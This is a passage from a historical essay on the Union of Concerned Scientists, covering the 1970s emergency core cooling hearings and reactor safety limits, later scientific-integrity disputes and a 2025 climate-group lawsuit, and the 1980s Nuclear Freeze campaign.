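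Until the mid-1960s the AEC relied on the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor, to hold in radioactivity if everything else failed. Larger reactors produced more heat after shutdown, but manufacturers did not enlarge the containment in proportion. In a 1967 report, an AEC task force acknowledged that a molten core might break through the containment within hours or days. The AEC published the report with a press release that did not mention its findings, according to *Containing the Atom*, a history by J. Samuel Walker of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. If the containment might fail, public safety depended mainly on emergency cooling.

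### The failed tests and the first limits

In November and December 1970, researchers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated the core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure held this water back, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

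The model had only one loop of pipes, whereas power reactors have two to four, so in a real accident more water might have reached the core by another path. One of the scientists said they felt "pretty sure we can flood the core" but could not say how large the margin of safety was. The tests proved little about a full-sized reactor, but they showed that the methods the AEC used to predict such accidents when licensing plants could be badly wrong.

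Tests of cladding at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee were also worrying. Industry experiments had indicated that the tubes would swell by no more than 60 per cent, but Oak Ridge found that they might swell by more than 100 per cent. Manufacturers said the cladding would hold up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C), but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. A temperature limit alone was therefore not enough, because cladding could also fail after longer exposure to a lower temperature.

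The AEC was poorly prepared to investigate further. It had cut spending on water-reactor safety from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million, while giving priority to the breeder reactor, which would make more fuel than it used. The Idaho researchers had already dismantled their model, and eight of the twelve people on that work were about to lose their jobs. The AEC kept the results from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress, until two members heard about them on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971.

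On 19 June the AEC issued interim limits without waiting for its task force to finish. The cladding could not get hotter than 2,300°F (1,260°C), and no more than 1 per cent of it could react with steam or water. Manufacturers also had to assume that the emergency water injected during the first rush of steam would miss the core.

UCS replied in July that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in a loss-of-coolant accident. It asked the AEC to stop issuing operating licences until the matter was settled and to have independent experts assess the plants already running. Walker notes that UCS provided no new technical information but explained the problem in terms journalists could easily follow, and the television networks covered it. In October UCS argued that the 2,300°F limit was too high and that the computer programs for predicting accidents were "highly inadequate". It added that the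 AEC was simply assuming the core would keep its shape.

Some of the AEC's own scientists had similar doubts, though they avoided UCS's alarming language. William Cottrell, director of the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted the limit would prevent brittleness under all conditions. This is good evidence that UCS's technical criticisms were reasonable, even though Kendall and Ford were outsiders to the field.

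### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

Opponents of individual plants kept raising emergency cooling at licensing hearings, and the AEC hoped to settle the question with a single national hearing. It opened on 27 January 1972 and held its last session on 25 July 1973. The participants included the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of electricity companies, three states, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of about sixty citizens' groups and individuals. UCS was the coalition's technical arm. Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, called it the first public hearing that allowed outsiders to investigate how the AEC made its safety policy. They also pointed out that the three-member board taking the evidence worked for the AEC.

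According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), the hearing board had sat for 122 days by April 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The citizens' coalition had used more than 50 of those days to question other participants' witnesses. The AEC had released tens of thousands of pages of documents, including internal memos and drafts that it could have kept private.

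The most damaging evidence came from the AEC's side. Two members of the regulatory staff largely disagreed with the staff's original position, and their views went into the record. Five witnesses came from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, which ran the Idaho tests, and some of them disagreed with the staff on technical points. The intervenors could therefore point to disagreement among government experts, which was more persuasive than having a particle physicist and an economist challenge the whole nuclear industry.

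In its closing argument as a party to the hearing, the staff maintained that most knowledgeable experts considered its revised proposals cautious and that the remaining disagreements were narrow. The AEC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, partly supported this position. The commissioners refused to summon the committee's 15 members as witnesses, but the committee answered written questions. It said that parts of the analysis had not yet "proven to be conservative", but that reactors could still operate without undue risk.

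The commissioners and the board limited what UCS could argue at the hearing by excluding the causes of a pipe break, its probability and the consequences of a meltdown. They reasoned that a rule about emergency cooling should assume the accident had happened. These limits kept an already enormous hearing manageable, but 122 days of testimony could not establish how dangerous nuclear power was as a result.

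### The final limits and what they cost

The AEC announced its final rule in December 1973. The table compares it with the interim limits.

| Subject | Interim limits, 1971 | Final rule, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest cladding | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Oxidation at the worst point | No separate limit | 17% of the cladding's thickness |
| Reaction across the whole core | 1% of the cladding | 1%, expressed as hydrogen produced |
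| Swelling and bursting of tubes | No explicit calculation | Explicit calculation wherever they would occur |

*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces the origin of the 17 per cent figure. (LOCA stands for loss-of-coolant accident.) Hobson, a researcher at Oak Ridge, had heated cladding tubes in steam, dropped them into water, cut them into rings and squashed the rings. Steam turns the surface of the metal into brittle oxide, and oxygen spreading inward makes the next layer brittle too, so only the metal in the middle still bends. At 275°F (135°C), roughly the temperature of the water refilling a core, the rings lost all their ductility once the brittle layers made up 44 per cent of the original wall.

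The AEC's staff then needed a limit that manufacturers could calculate. They used a standard equation for how fast zirconium reacts with steam and found that at any temperature the calculated reaction reached 17 per cent before the brittle layers reached 44 per cent. The two figures differ because much of the metal in the second brittle layer has absorbed oxygen without turning into oxide.

Nobody could calculate all the stresses of a real accident, so the commissioners decided that "retention of ductility in the Zircaloy is the best guarantee" that the tubes would stay intact. This reasoning was close to UCS's argument that regulators should not trust calculations they could not check. The commissioners did not rely on encouraging experiments in which hot tubes survived sudden cooling, because the tubes in those experiments could usually shrink freely, whereas in a reactor the surrounding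 structure might hold them in place and pull on them.

The limits burdened the industry mainly through lost output, because reactors could meet them by running at lower power, which keeps the cladding cooler in an accident. In 1971 observers expected the interim limits to cut power by 7 or 8 per cent at two Turkey Point reactors in Florida and by 2 per cent, or about 18 megawatts out of 916, at Indian Point II in New York. Some plants would also have to refuel more often. The trade journal *Nucleonics Week* reported a "shock wave through the industry", though manufacturers did not consider the limits unreasonable. During the hearing, manufacturers and electricity companies said that even the staff's revised proposals were cautious, and at least one participant defended a limit of 2,700°F.

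UCS obtained a lower temperature limit and a new oxidation limit, but not the halt in licensing it wanted. It also lost in court in June 1974, when a federal appeals court upheld the Pilgrim licence (Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974)). The following year the same court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down or restrict 20 plants over emergency cooling (Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975)).

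Some of the tightening would probably have happened without UCS. The staff attributed both new limits to government scientists' experiments on brittle zirconium, and the AEC had already foreseen a combination of temperature and oxidation limits in its 1971 policy. But the AEC had tried to keep the first results quiet and then to close the matter within weeks. Without organised opponents who could ask technical questions, it would have been under much less pressure to release its memos or let its dissenting experts speak in public.

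### The AEC's break-up and the Reactor Safety Study

Critics had long complained that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The hearings gave them an example, since the AEC had spent less on the safety of existing reactors while pushing for a new kind. In 1973 the AEC itself asked Congress to separate the two functions, and in October 1974 President Ford signed a law that did so. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and a new energy research agency took over development.

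The emergency cooling dispute contributed to the breakup of the AEC, but the energy crisis was probably more important. After the oil embargo of 1973, the government wanted one agency to develop every source of energy, and an agency devoted to atomic energy no longer made sense. Congress might have broken up the AEC even without the dispute, though perhaps without creating a commission whose only job was regulation.

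The AEC had meanwhile commissioned the Reactor Safety Study from Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, to estimate the probabilities and consequences that the hearings had excluded. His team listed the failures that could start an accident, then estimated the chance that each safety system would fail to stop it. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of reactor operation and emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, the two should coincide once in a million years. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the failures are independent. If one earthquake can both break the pipe and disable the pumps, the true risk may be far higher.

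In November 1974, UCS and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, said that the draft seriously underestimated the hazards of reactor accidents, as *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (Gruss, 1974) reported. Rasmussen's final version of 1975 put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, a review for the NRC under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. The critics were therefore right that the numbers looked more precise than they were, but the Lewis review did not establish that the true risk was higher.

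On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators, misled by their instruments, thought the system had too much water and reduced the flow. About half the core melted, but the containment held and little radioactivity escaped.

The Three Mile Island accident supported some of UCS's concerns but not its main prediction, which was about emergency cooling. American reactors had by then run for only a few hundred reactor-years. Even over 500 reactor-years, Rasmussen's estimate gives only a 2.5 per cent chance of a meltdown. One accident cannot disprove that estimate, but it suggests the true rate was higher. But emergency cooling had worked until operators turned it down. The hearings had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, while the accident began with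 a small leak that operators misunderstood. UCS experts advised the investigations that followed, and regulators told manufacturers to study small leaks more realistically.

### Was UCS right about emergency cooling?

The Idaho station eventually built the reactor it needed to test the question properly. The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor could produce 50 megawatts of heat and had a core 1.7 metres long, about half the usual length, according to Reeder and Berta's *The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) Facility*. One set of pipes represented the three unbroken loops of a large reactor, and another represented the broken loop. Scaling the reactor down distorted its proportions, so the results still did not apply exactly to a full-sized plant.

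Researchers ran the first test with a working nuclear core on 9 December 1978. They opened valves to simulate a complete break in a main pipe, and emergency water cooled the core. The cladding reached roughly 1,000°F, less than half the limit. Later large-break tests at higher power produced higher temperatures but also stayed below the limit. UCS's claim that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" was therefore wrong, at least for systems that worked as designed.

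UCS had a stronger case when it said that the AEC had too little evidence. In 1967 the AEC expected to begin nuclear tests at Idaho in 1971. The tests began seven years late, and in the meantime the number of operating plants grew from 11 to about 70. The cooling systems proved adequate, but nobody could have been sure of that when most of those plants received their licences.

Experiments since the hearings also support strict limits on the cladding. Hache and Chung describe Japanese tests in the early 1980s that held the tubes in place while water cooled them. The 17 per cent oxidation limit was enough to protect these tubes but left much less margin than for tubes that could shrink freely. In a French test, a rod broke into pieces after about 16 per cent oxidation, but at about 1,330°C, well above the permitted temperature. So the oxidation limit would not have been safe without the temperature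 limit. The NRC still used both limits more than thirty years later.

The AEC's calculation methods proved too strict. In the Federal Register (1988), the NRC announced that cladding in a real accident would be much cooler than the 1973 methods predicted, and that the rule was "unnecessarily" restricting some reactors and raising the cost of electricity. The NRC let companies use more realistic calculations, provided they allowed for uncertainty, but kept the 2,200°F limit. It also judged that raising a reactor's power by 5 per cent would add negligible risk.

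Supporters of nuclear power can object that such restrictions harmed the environment. A 1,000-megawatt plant running 70 per cent of the time would lose about 300,000 megawatt-hours a year if an unnecessary rule reduced its output by 5 per cent. Coal plants making up the difference would emit roughly 300,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as well as soot and other pollutants that shorten lives.

The halt in licensing would have done much more harm. The AEC had more than fifty applications before it in 1971, and waiting for test results from the Idaho reactor could have stopped licensing for more than seven years. Coal would have supplied much of the missing electricity. UCS could reply that a halt would have made the AEC finish the tests sooner, which is plausible because the AEC had given them so little priority.

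UCS is harder to blame for the general decline of nuclear power in the United States. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973, interest rates rose and builders ran far over their budgets. Stricter regulation, for which UCS consistently campaigned, also raised construction costs, especially after Three Mile Island. The emergency cooling rule itself can explain only a small part of the decline, since its main effect was to reduce some plants' output by a few per cent.

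### Scientific integrity and the climate lawsuit

UCS had learned that its best evidence could come from an agency's own documents and scientists. In the 2000s it began to campaign on how the government treated its scientists. In February 2004 it published a statement in which more than 60 prominent scientists, including 20 Nobel laureates, accused President George W. Bush's administration of suppressing or distorting research and of choosing advisers for their politics. Among other examples, they cited the White House's editing of a climate change section in an environmental report.

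John Marburger, a physicist and Bush's science adviser, answered the accusations one by one that April. He argued that many were inaccurate, that others had ordinary explanations, and that UCS had presented unrelated incidents as a pattern. The individual incidents could be checked against drafts and letters. Judging the broader charge, that this administration was much worse than earlier ones, required comparing it with them, and winning a Nobel Prize in physics did not qualify anyone to do that.

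In 2009 President Obama ordered his science office to draw up rules on scientific integrity, and agencies later adopted policies to protect research from political interference. UCS had helped make this a political issue, though Obama also had an interest in contrasting himself with Bush. President Biden strengthened the policies in 2021. In May 2025 President Trump told agencies to return to the earlier versions and put political appointees in charge of enforcing new standards. Because presidents had created most of these protections by order, their successors could remove them the same way.

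Another dispute that year involved the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires outside groups advising the government to hold open meetings, release their records and have balanced membership. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five scientists for a Climate Working Group, and they wrote a July 2025 report questioning how serious global warming was (Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026)). The group met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The administration used the report to support its proposal to repeal the endangerment finding, the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which is the basis for regulating them.

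UCS and the Environmental Defense Fund sued on 12 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *‘Secret’ Group Led Broad Climate Rule Rollback, Lawsuit Says* (2025) summarised their claim that the government had broken the 1972 law by forming the group and relying on its undisclosed work. Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025) reported that Judge William Young ruled on 17 September that the law applied to the group, but refused to issue a preliminary injunction because he found no irreparable injury.

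The Justice Department later stopped contesting the violation, and Young ordered the Energy Department to hand over the group's records within two weeks (E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). On 30 January 2026 he entered a judgment that the violations were "established as a matter of law" (quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*, 2026).

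The plaintiffs won on procedure, so Young did not have to decide whether the five scientists were right about the climate. A group that had met openly could have published the same report. But the records let other scientists see how the authors had worked, much as the AEC's memos had in 1972.

### How a membership organisation keeps its technical standing

UCS has had more than 100,000 members, but only about a fifth of them were physical scientists, according to EBSCO. Critics have argued that its name is therefore misleading and that it cannot speak for the scientific community. Kendall answered that UCS was open about who supported it and circulated its statements among scientists before publishing them. He also thought that scientists were the best people to address technical problems affecting society and that they had a duty to do so.

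Kendall's answer is convincing for a particular technical report, because readers can find out who wrote it and check the evidence. A report by a few well-qualified authors is no less accurate because an organisation with many lay members publishes it. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, for instance, co-authored UCS's calculations on missile defence in the 1980s. But UCS has also taken positions on subjects as different as farming, transport and population, and these authors' expertise does not cover them all.

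Taking positions on many issues can also make an organisation predictable. If UCS always found that the facts favoured stricter regulation, officials would have reason to suspect that it had chosen its conclusions first, even when its calculations were correct. Researchers have run experiments to test whether the public is similarly suspicious of advocates.

An organisation can reduce this suspicion by publishing findings that are awkward for its own side. In 2018 UCS warned that closing unprofitable nuclear plants early could increase carbon emissions, and it supported financial help for those that met strict safety standards. UCS had criticised the nuclear industry for almost fifty years, so the warning was hard to dismiss as industry propaganda.

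## The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student in military policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. By the end of 1982, voters in nine states had endorsed her Nuclear Freeze, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a version of it. The Senate rejected it, and President Reagan never negotiated a freeze. The campaign had far more supporters than UCS or any earlier scientists' group, and few of them were experts on weapons.

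### Forsberg's proposal

Forsberg learned about arms control at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, where she began as a typist and became an editor. According to a book excerpt published by Macmillan, she found out there that the test-ban negotiators of 1963 had failed to agree on whether to allow seven inspections a year or three, and wondered, "Why not compromise on five?" She kept looking for terms that treated the United States and the Soviet Union alike.

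In 1980 Randall Forsberg founded the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies in Massachusetts. The institute produced analysis to inform officials and wrote proposals that could win public support, according to Knopf's *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018).

Forsberg had been speaking to peace groups since 1975. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the historian Lawrence Wittner describes her December 1979 speech to a large anti-nuclear coalition whose main groups already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making nuclear weapons. She told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop. She had earlier wanted to campaign against military intervention abroad as well, but dropped that idea. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, she explained that the goal "had to be simple, effective and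 bilateral in order to involve people".

Her institute and three religious peace groups published the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in April 1980. She gave more detail in *Scientific American* in November 1982. Both countries would stop:

- producing plutonium and uranium-235 for weapons
- testing nuclear weapons and assembling warheads
- testing, producing and deploying missiles that carry nuclear warheads
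- producing and deploying additional aircraft designed mainly to deliver nuclear weapons.

Under the proposed freeze, the United States and the Soviet Union could repair their existing weapons, or replace them with the same type, until they agreed on reductions. Maintaining the weapons would require some exceptions to the freeze. Hydrogen bombs contain tritium, half of which decays every 12 years, so each country would have to keep some reactors running to replace it.

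Forsberg thought the halt was urgent because both countries were developing counterforce weapons, which are accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack may launch them as soon as its sensors indicate one, and a false alarm could then start a war. In *The Nuclear Freeze*, the physicists Feiveson and von Hippel (1983) quoted a report by President Carter that called such a launch "the most potentially destabilizing and dangerous response option" open to Soviet leaders. A ban on missile tests would gradually make each side less confident that its missiles could hit silos. It would weaken deterrence less, because retaliating against a city requires much less accuracy.

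### Town meetings, churches and referendums

Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups and the middle-class public, and only then to enter electoral politics. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts ignored this sequence and put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, on the same day Reagan won the presidency.

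A national conference followed in March 1981. The organisers put their headquarters in St. Louis, away from the peace groups of the East Coast, to appeal to ordinary voters. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings supported a freeze.

The Reagan administration unintentionally did much to help the campaign when its officials talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war, asked for much larger defence budgets and delayed negotiations. Physicians for Social Responsibility gave talks on what a nuclear war would do to people, which doctors could discuss with authority without knowing much about missiles. UCS also campaigned on the danger of nuclear war, as it had since at least 1977, when it issued its *Scientists' Declaration on the Nuclear Arms Race*.

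Most large religious bodies endorsed the freeze, including the Roman Catholic Church and the National Council of Churches. Some of their leaders went much further than the *Call* and questioned deterrence itself. The Catholic bishops had declared in 1976 that even threatening to attack civilians was wrong, although Cardinal Terence Cooke of New York considered deterrence "morally tolerable" while governments looked for something better. Clergy who disagreed about deterrence could still support the freeze.

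On 12 June 1982 demonstrators marched in New York to support the freeze and more spending on "human needs". An FBI official put the crowd at 500,000, the Associated Press at 750,000 and Wittner at nearly a million.

Ten states voted on the freeze in autumn 1982, and all but Arizona approved it. Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)* lists Wisconsin as the first state to approve such a measure. *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states* (Jagoda, 1982) reported that eight more states followed in November, and that the vote averaged about 60 per cent to 40 across all the places that passed it.

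| State | Share voting yes | What the measure asked for |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 66.0% | A freeze, with the savings going to tax cuts and social services |
| Oregon | 61.5% | A letter from the governor to Reagan |
| Rhode Island | 58.7% | An American proposal to the Soviet Union |
| California | 52.3% | A letter from the governor to Reagan and other officials |
| Arizona | Defeated | A letter from the governor, and an annual "Peace Sunday" |

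About a third of the country's electorate could vote on the question, but the results did not bind the federal government. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) objected that a yes-or-no ballot let people express a general hope for peace without considering the details, and pointed out that Americans had also told pollsters for twenty years that they opposed any agreement that left their country inferior. This is a fair objection to treating the results as approval of Forsberg's terms. Opinion polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72 per cent in favour, well above the usual vote in the referendums. Support may have weakened when voters heard both sides, although the states that voted were not a random sample.

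### The votes in Congress

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982, and two representatives introduced the same text in the House. The resolution was milder than the *Call* because it asked the two governments to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze rather than stop at once. Reagan supported a rival resolution that called for reductions to equal levels before any freeze. On 5 August the House chose a similar alternative by 204 votes to 202.

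Freeze supporters claimed that the November elections gave them 20 to 30 more seats. On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, and both sides claimed victory. Opponents had added many amendments before the vote, and according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, the resolution had become "a complex set of sometimes contradictory provisions". It still put a freeze before reductions, but the freeze would end if reductions did not follow within a set time.

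Kennedy then offered the freeze as an amendment to a bill on the national debt, and on 31 October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set it aside. He and his allies had expected to lose, but they wanted every senator on record before the election year.

The resolutions had no legal force. Some members of Congress voted for both the freeze and the MX, a large new missile that the freeze would have banned. The campaign may have had more practical effect in December 1982, when Congress held up money to produce the MX. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits the movement with this and says that no modern president had lost such a vote on a major weapon. But Congress only delayed the money, and the MX later entered service.

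### Why arms-control specialists disagreed

Many veterans of earlier campaigns supported the freeze. In April 1982, to answer the charge that a freeze was unworkable, the Federation of American Scientists listed twenty people with arms control experience who had endorsed the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution. They included Bethe, Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and York, who had opposed missile defence in 1969. The list also included William Colby, a former director of the CIA, who knew better than most what American intelligence could detect.

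Other specialists had supported the SALT agreements, which limited strategic weapons in the 1970s, but thought the freeze too blunt. They expected it to take years to negotiate and wanted the Senate to approve the SALT II treaty, which the two governments had already signed. Some doubted that a freeze was practical but endorsed it anyway to pressure Reagan, and their names added to the campaign's technical authority.

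The Union of Concerned Scientists joined the freeze movement but was more willing than many peace groups to bargain with the Pentagon. It was open to stronger conventional forces in exchange for less reliance on nuclear weapons. Some on the left considered this a bad trade.

Specialists disagreed most about verification. Supporters argued that a complete halt would be easier to check than a partial one. Any new missile would violate a complete halt, whereas inspectors enforcing a limit of 100 new missiles a year would have to count them. Plants that make plutonium or enrich uranium are large and hard to hide. The United States and the Soviet Union each had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, so secretly building 100 more would have enlarged either arsenal by at most 0.5 per cent.

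Critics replied that inspectors might never find a small workshop assembling warheads. Many aircraft and cruise missiles could also carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Forsberg suggested allowing only conventional versions, permitting one-for-one replacement, or leaving the vehicles out of the freeze and controlling their warheads. Each option needed detailed rules, and the SALT II negotiators had already found it hard to agree on what counted as a heavy bomber. Supporters were right that small violations would hardly matter against such large arsenals, but critics had good reason to doubt that negotiators could finish quickly.

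The critics also pointed out that a freeze would preserve the dangerous weapons already in place. The Soviet Union had large, accurate missiles that threatened American silos, and under a freeze the United States could not have replaced its vulnerable missiles with mobile ones. Soviet air defences could keep improving against ageing American bombers. Forsberg's supporters thought submarines and bombers would still deter an attack, and they were probably right for some years. But the critics' objection did not depend on the Soviet Union being ahead, and the *Call* had no good answer to it.

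### Would a freeze have favoured the Soviet Union?

Reagan said that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would make permanent. The Heritage Foundation counted three new or much improved American strategic missiles since 1971 and at least nineteen Soviet ones. Supporters of the freeze answered that the Soviet Union had more and larger missiles but the United States had more strategic warheads, more long-range bombers and better cruise missiles. Either side could seem to be ahead, depending on what one counted, and each could destroy the other's cities many times over.

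Reagan's argument was stronger in Europe. The Soviet Union had about 600 intermediate-range missiles that could strike American allies, and the United States had no comparable missiles there. NATO planned to deploy some starting in 1983, and a freeze would have prevented that. Forsberg's supporters thought the overall nuclear balance mattered more than the balance in one region, but that would have been hard to explain to West Germans, who were within range of the Soviet missiles.

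### The charge that Moscow steered the campaign

In October 1982 Reagan said that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. On 11 November he told reporters that foreign agents had helped "instigate" and create the movement. He relied partly on articles in *Reader's Digest*. *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, by the magazine's editor John Barron, called the movement "penetrated, manipulated and distorted to an amazing degree".

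Congress had already heard evidence on this in July 1982, when Edward O'Malley of the FBI told the House Intelligence Committee that the KGB had secretly sent money to the American Communist Party. He said that Communists and the US Peace Council, an affiliate of the Soviet-controlled World Peace Council, had helped plan the New York march, but he did not credit them with its large turnout. In January 1983 Reagan's national security adviser sent him extracts from the testimony and told him that it directly supported his statement, according to a memorandum in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982).

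The committee's chairman, Edward Boland, concluded the opposite, saying the hearings provided no evidence that the Soviets "direct, manage or manipulate" the freeze movement. A bar association newsletter in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures"* (1983) pointed out that this was Boland's own opinion, since the committee had not voted, and that the Republican Bill Young disagreed.

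Boland then asked the FBI for a fuller report, which Young released in March 1983. According to the Associated Press account in the Michigan Daily (1983), the FBI confirmed that the Soviet Union was using front groups and looking for activists to recruit. But it did not believe that the Soviets had "achieved a dominant role" in the movement or that they directly controlled or manipulated it.

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called for a halt to new missiles in Europe in February 1981, ten months after Forsberg published the *Call*. This also contradicts Reagan's later claim that Brezhnev had been the first to propose a freeze. The United States had proposed a partial freeze in 1964, but the Soviet Union refused because it was behind at the time. Reagan objected to a freeze in 1982 for the same reason, arguing that the United States was behind.

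The Soviet government did see an advantage in the freeze and submitted its own version to the United Nations in October 1983, but this does not show that the idea came from Moscow. The accusation that it did seems to have done little damage to the campaign, since polls found almost the same support in 1983 as in 1982.

### Did the campaign change Reagan's policy?

The campaign's best-supported effect is on the timing of negotiations. Reagan had wanted to rebuild American forces before holding talks on strategic weapons. Three weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he invited the Soviet Union to join in large reductions. On 17 April he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and on 31 May he announced that talks would open in June.

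Reagan's staff later confirmed that they had taken the movement seriously. David Gergen, his communications director, recalled a widespread view that it was "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defence programme. Robert McFarlane, who became national security adviser in 1983, told Wittner that he had led a group from several agencies to organise speeches against the freeze. These are recollections, but neither man had an obvious reason to exaggerate the campaign's importance. Knopf, who had campaigned for the freeze as a student, concludes that the movement led to earlier talks but that protest had little influence on the details once negotiations began.

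Europeans deserve more of the credit for the separate talks on missiles in Europe. Reagan recalled, in a passage quoted by the History News Network, that his Secretary of State wanted early talks partly because support for unilateral disarmament was growing in West Germany and other countries. Reagan committed to talks in May 1981, when the Freeze was still a small campaign. That November he proposed that both sides give up all their intermediate-range missiles, which they agreed to do in the 1987 treaty.

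Wittner makes a much larger claim, that the Freeze and similar movements abroad led Reagan and his successor to sign the treaties of 1987 and 1991. He quotes Secretary of State George Shultz, who recalled Reagan saying in the autumn of 1983 that if arms control "remains an issue" he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. This suggests that public pressure was on Reagan's mind, though he may have already disliked nuclear weapons. At a Wilson Center event, a former government historian and a retired arms control negotiator agreed with Wittner's general argument but disputed important parts of it.

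Wittner also argues that the movement influenced Gorbachev, who met its leaders and said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, physicians and antiwar groups. Gorbachev had reason to please Western audiences, but he also took risks those groups had urged, such as the 1985 Soviet test moratorium. According to von Hippel, Gorbachev saw Western anti-nuclear movements as allies against the arms industries of both countries. The movements could have reassured him that many Western voters would welcome steps like the moratorium.

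The main rival explanation is Reagan's military build-up. ZNetwork's *It was the summer* quotes George Bush as saying, "The Russians couldn't keep up and it destroyed them." But the build-up was well under way by November 1983, when Soviet negotiators walked out in response to the first new American missiles in Europe. Soviet policy changed substantially only after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. The cost of competing may have influenced him, but his predecessors had faced the same cost and made different choices.

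The missiles in Europe are the strongest example for those who credit the build-up. If both countries had frozen their arsenals in 1982, the Soviet Union would have kept its 600 missiles, and the United States would have had no similar missiles to trade. The 1987 treaty therefore probably depended on a deployment that the Freeze had tried to stop, as well as on a Soviet leader willing to accept Reagan's offer.

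The Freeze's most plausible effects were to bring the strategic talks forward and to make Reagan speak more carefully about nuclear war. This conclusion would be stronger if White House papers from March to May 1982 gave public opinion as a reason for the date of the talks. In the early 1990s the United States was still deploying the Trident II submarine missile, which Forsberg's freeze would have banned, so Wittner goes too far when he says the campaign had achieved its objectives by then.

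### Why the campaign shrank

The campaign had helped bring about negotiations, which made its demand for a freeze seem less urgent. In March 1983 Reagan announced his missile-defence programme, which gave people frightened of nuclear war something else to hope for. After a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that September, it became harder to win support for an agreement with Moscow. Moderate senators promoted the "build-down", under which each country would retire two old warheads for every new one.

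In December 1983 the campaign's national conference decided to ask Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, provided that the Soviet Union stopped too. Unlike the earlier resolutions, this would have been binding, but the campaign lost supporters in Congress because members could no longer support the freeze and also vote for the MX missile. The Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, ran on a freeze in 1984 and lost heavily to Reagan. Press coverage had already fallen, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older disarmament group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy.

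### What Forsberg gained and lost

Forsberg reached an audience that no research institute could have. Earlier experts had tried to persuade officials with technical arguments, but the Freeze also gave politicians a reason to fear losing votes. The campaign collected 2.3 million signatures, and by November 1983 more than 370 city councils had endorsed it.

Forsberg could no longer control the proposal. Local activists decided when to put it to voters for the first time, and organisers in New Jersey and Michigan added demands about how to spend the savings. Members of Congress then rewrote it. The National Academies found that no authoritative, detailed version of the freeze existed, so supporters could mean different things by it. Forsberg had worked out possible rules for aircraft, submarines and tritium, but most voters saw only a sentence or two of the proposal.

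The simplicity that attracted members also made the campaign hard to adjust. A small group of experts could have dropped the hardest parts of the proposal and pressed for a ban on testing warheads and missiles, which was easier to verify. But leaders of a mass movement had to explain any such change to thousands of volunteers who had been asking for a complete halt. Forsberg kept some standing with officials, and Wittner says President George H. W. Bush's administration later used her as a consultant on nuclear policy.

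## Nuclear winter: a scientific finding used as an argument

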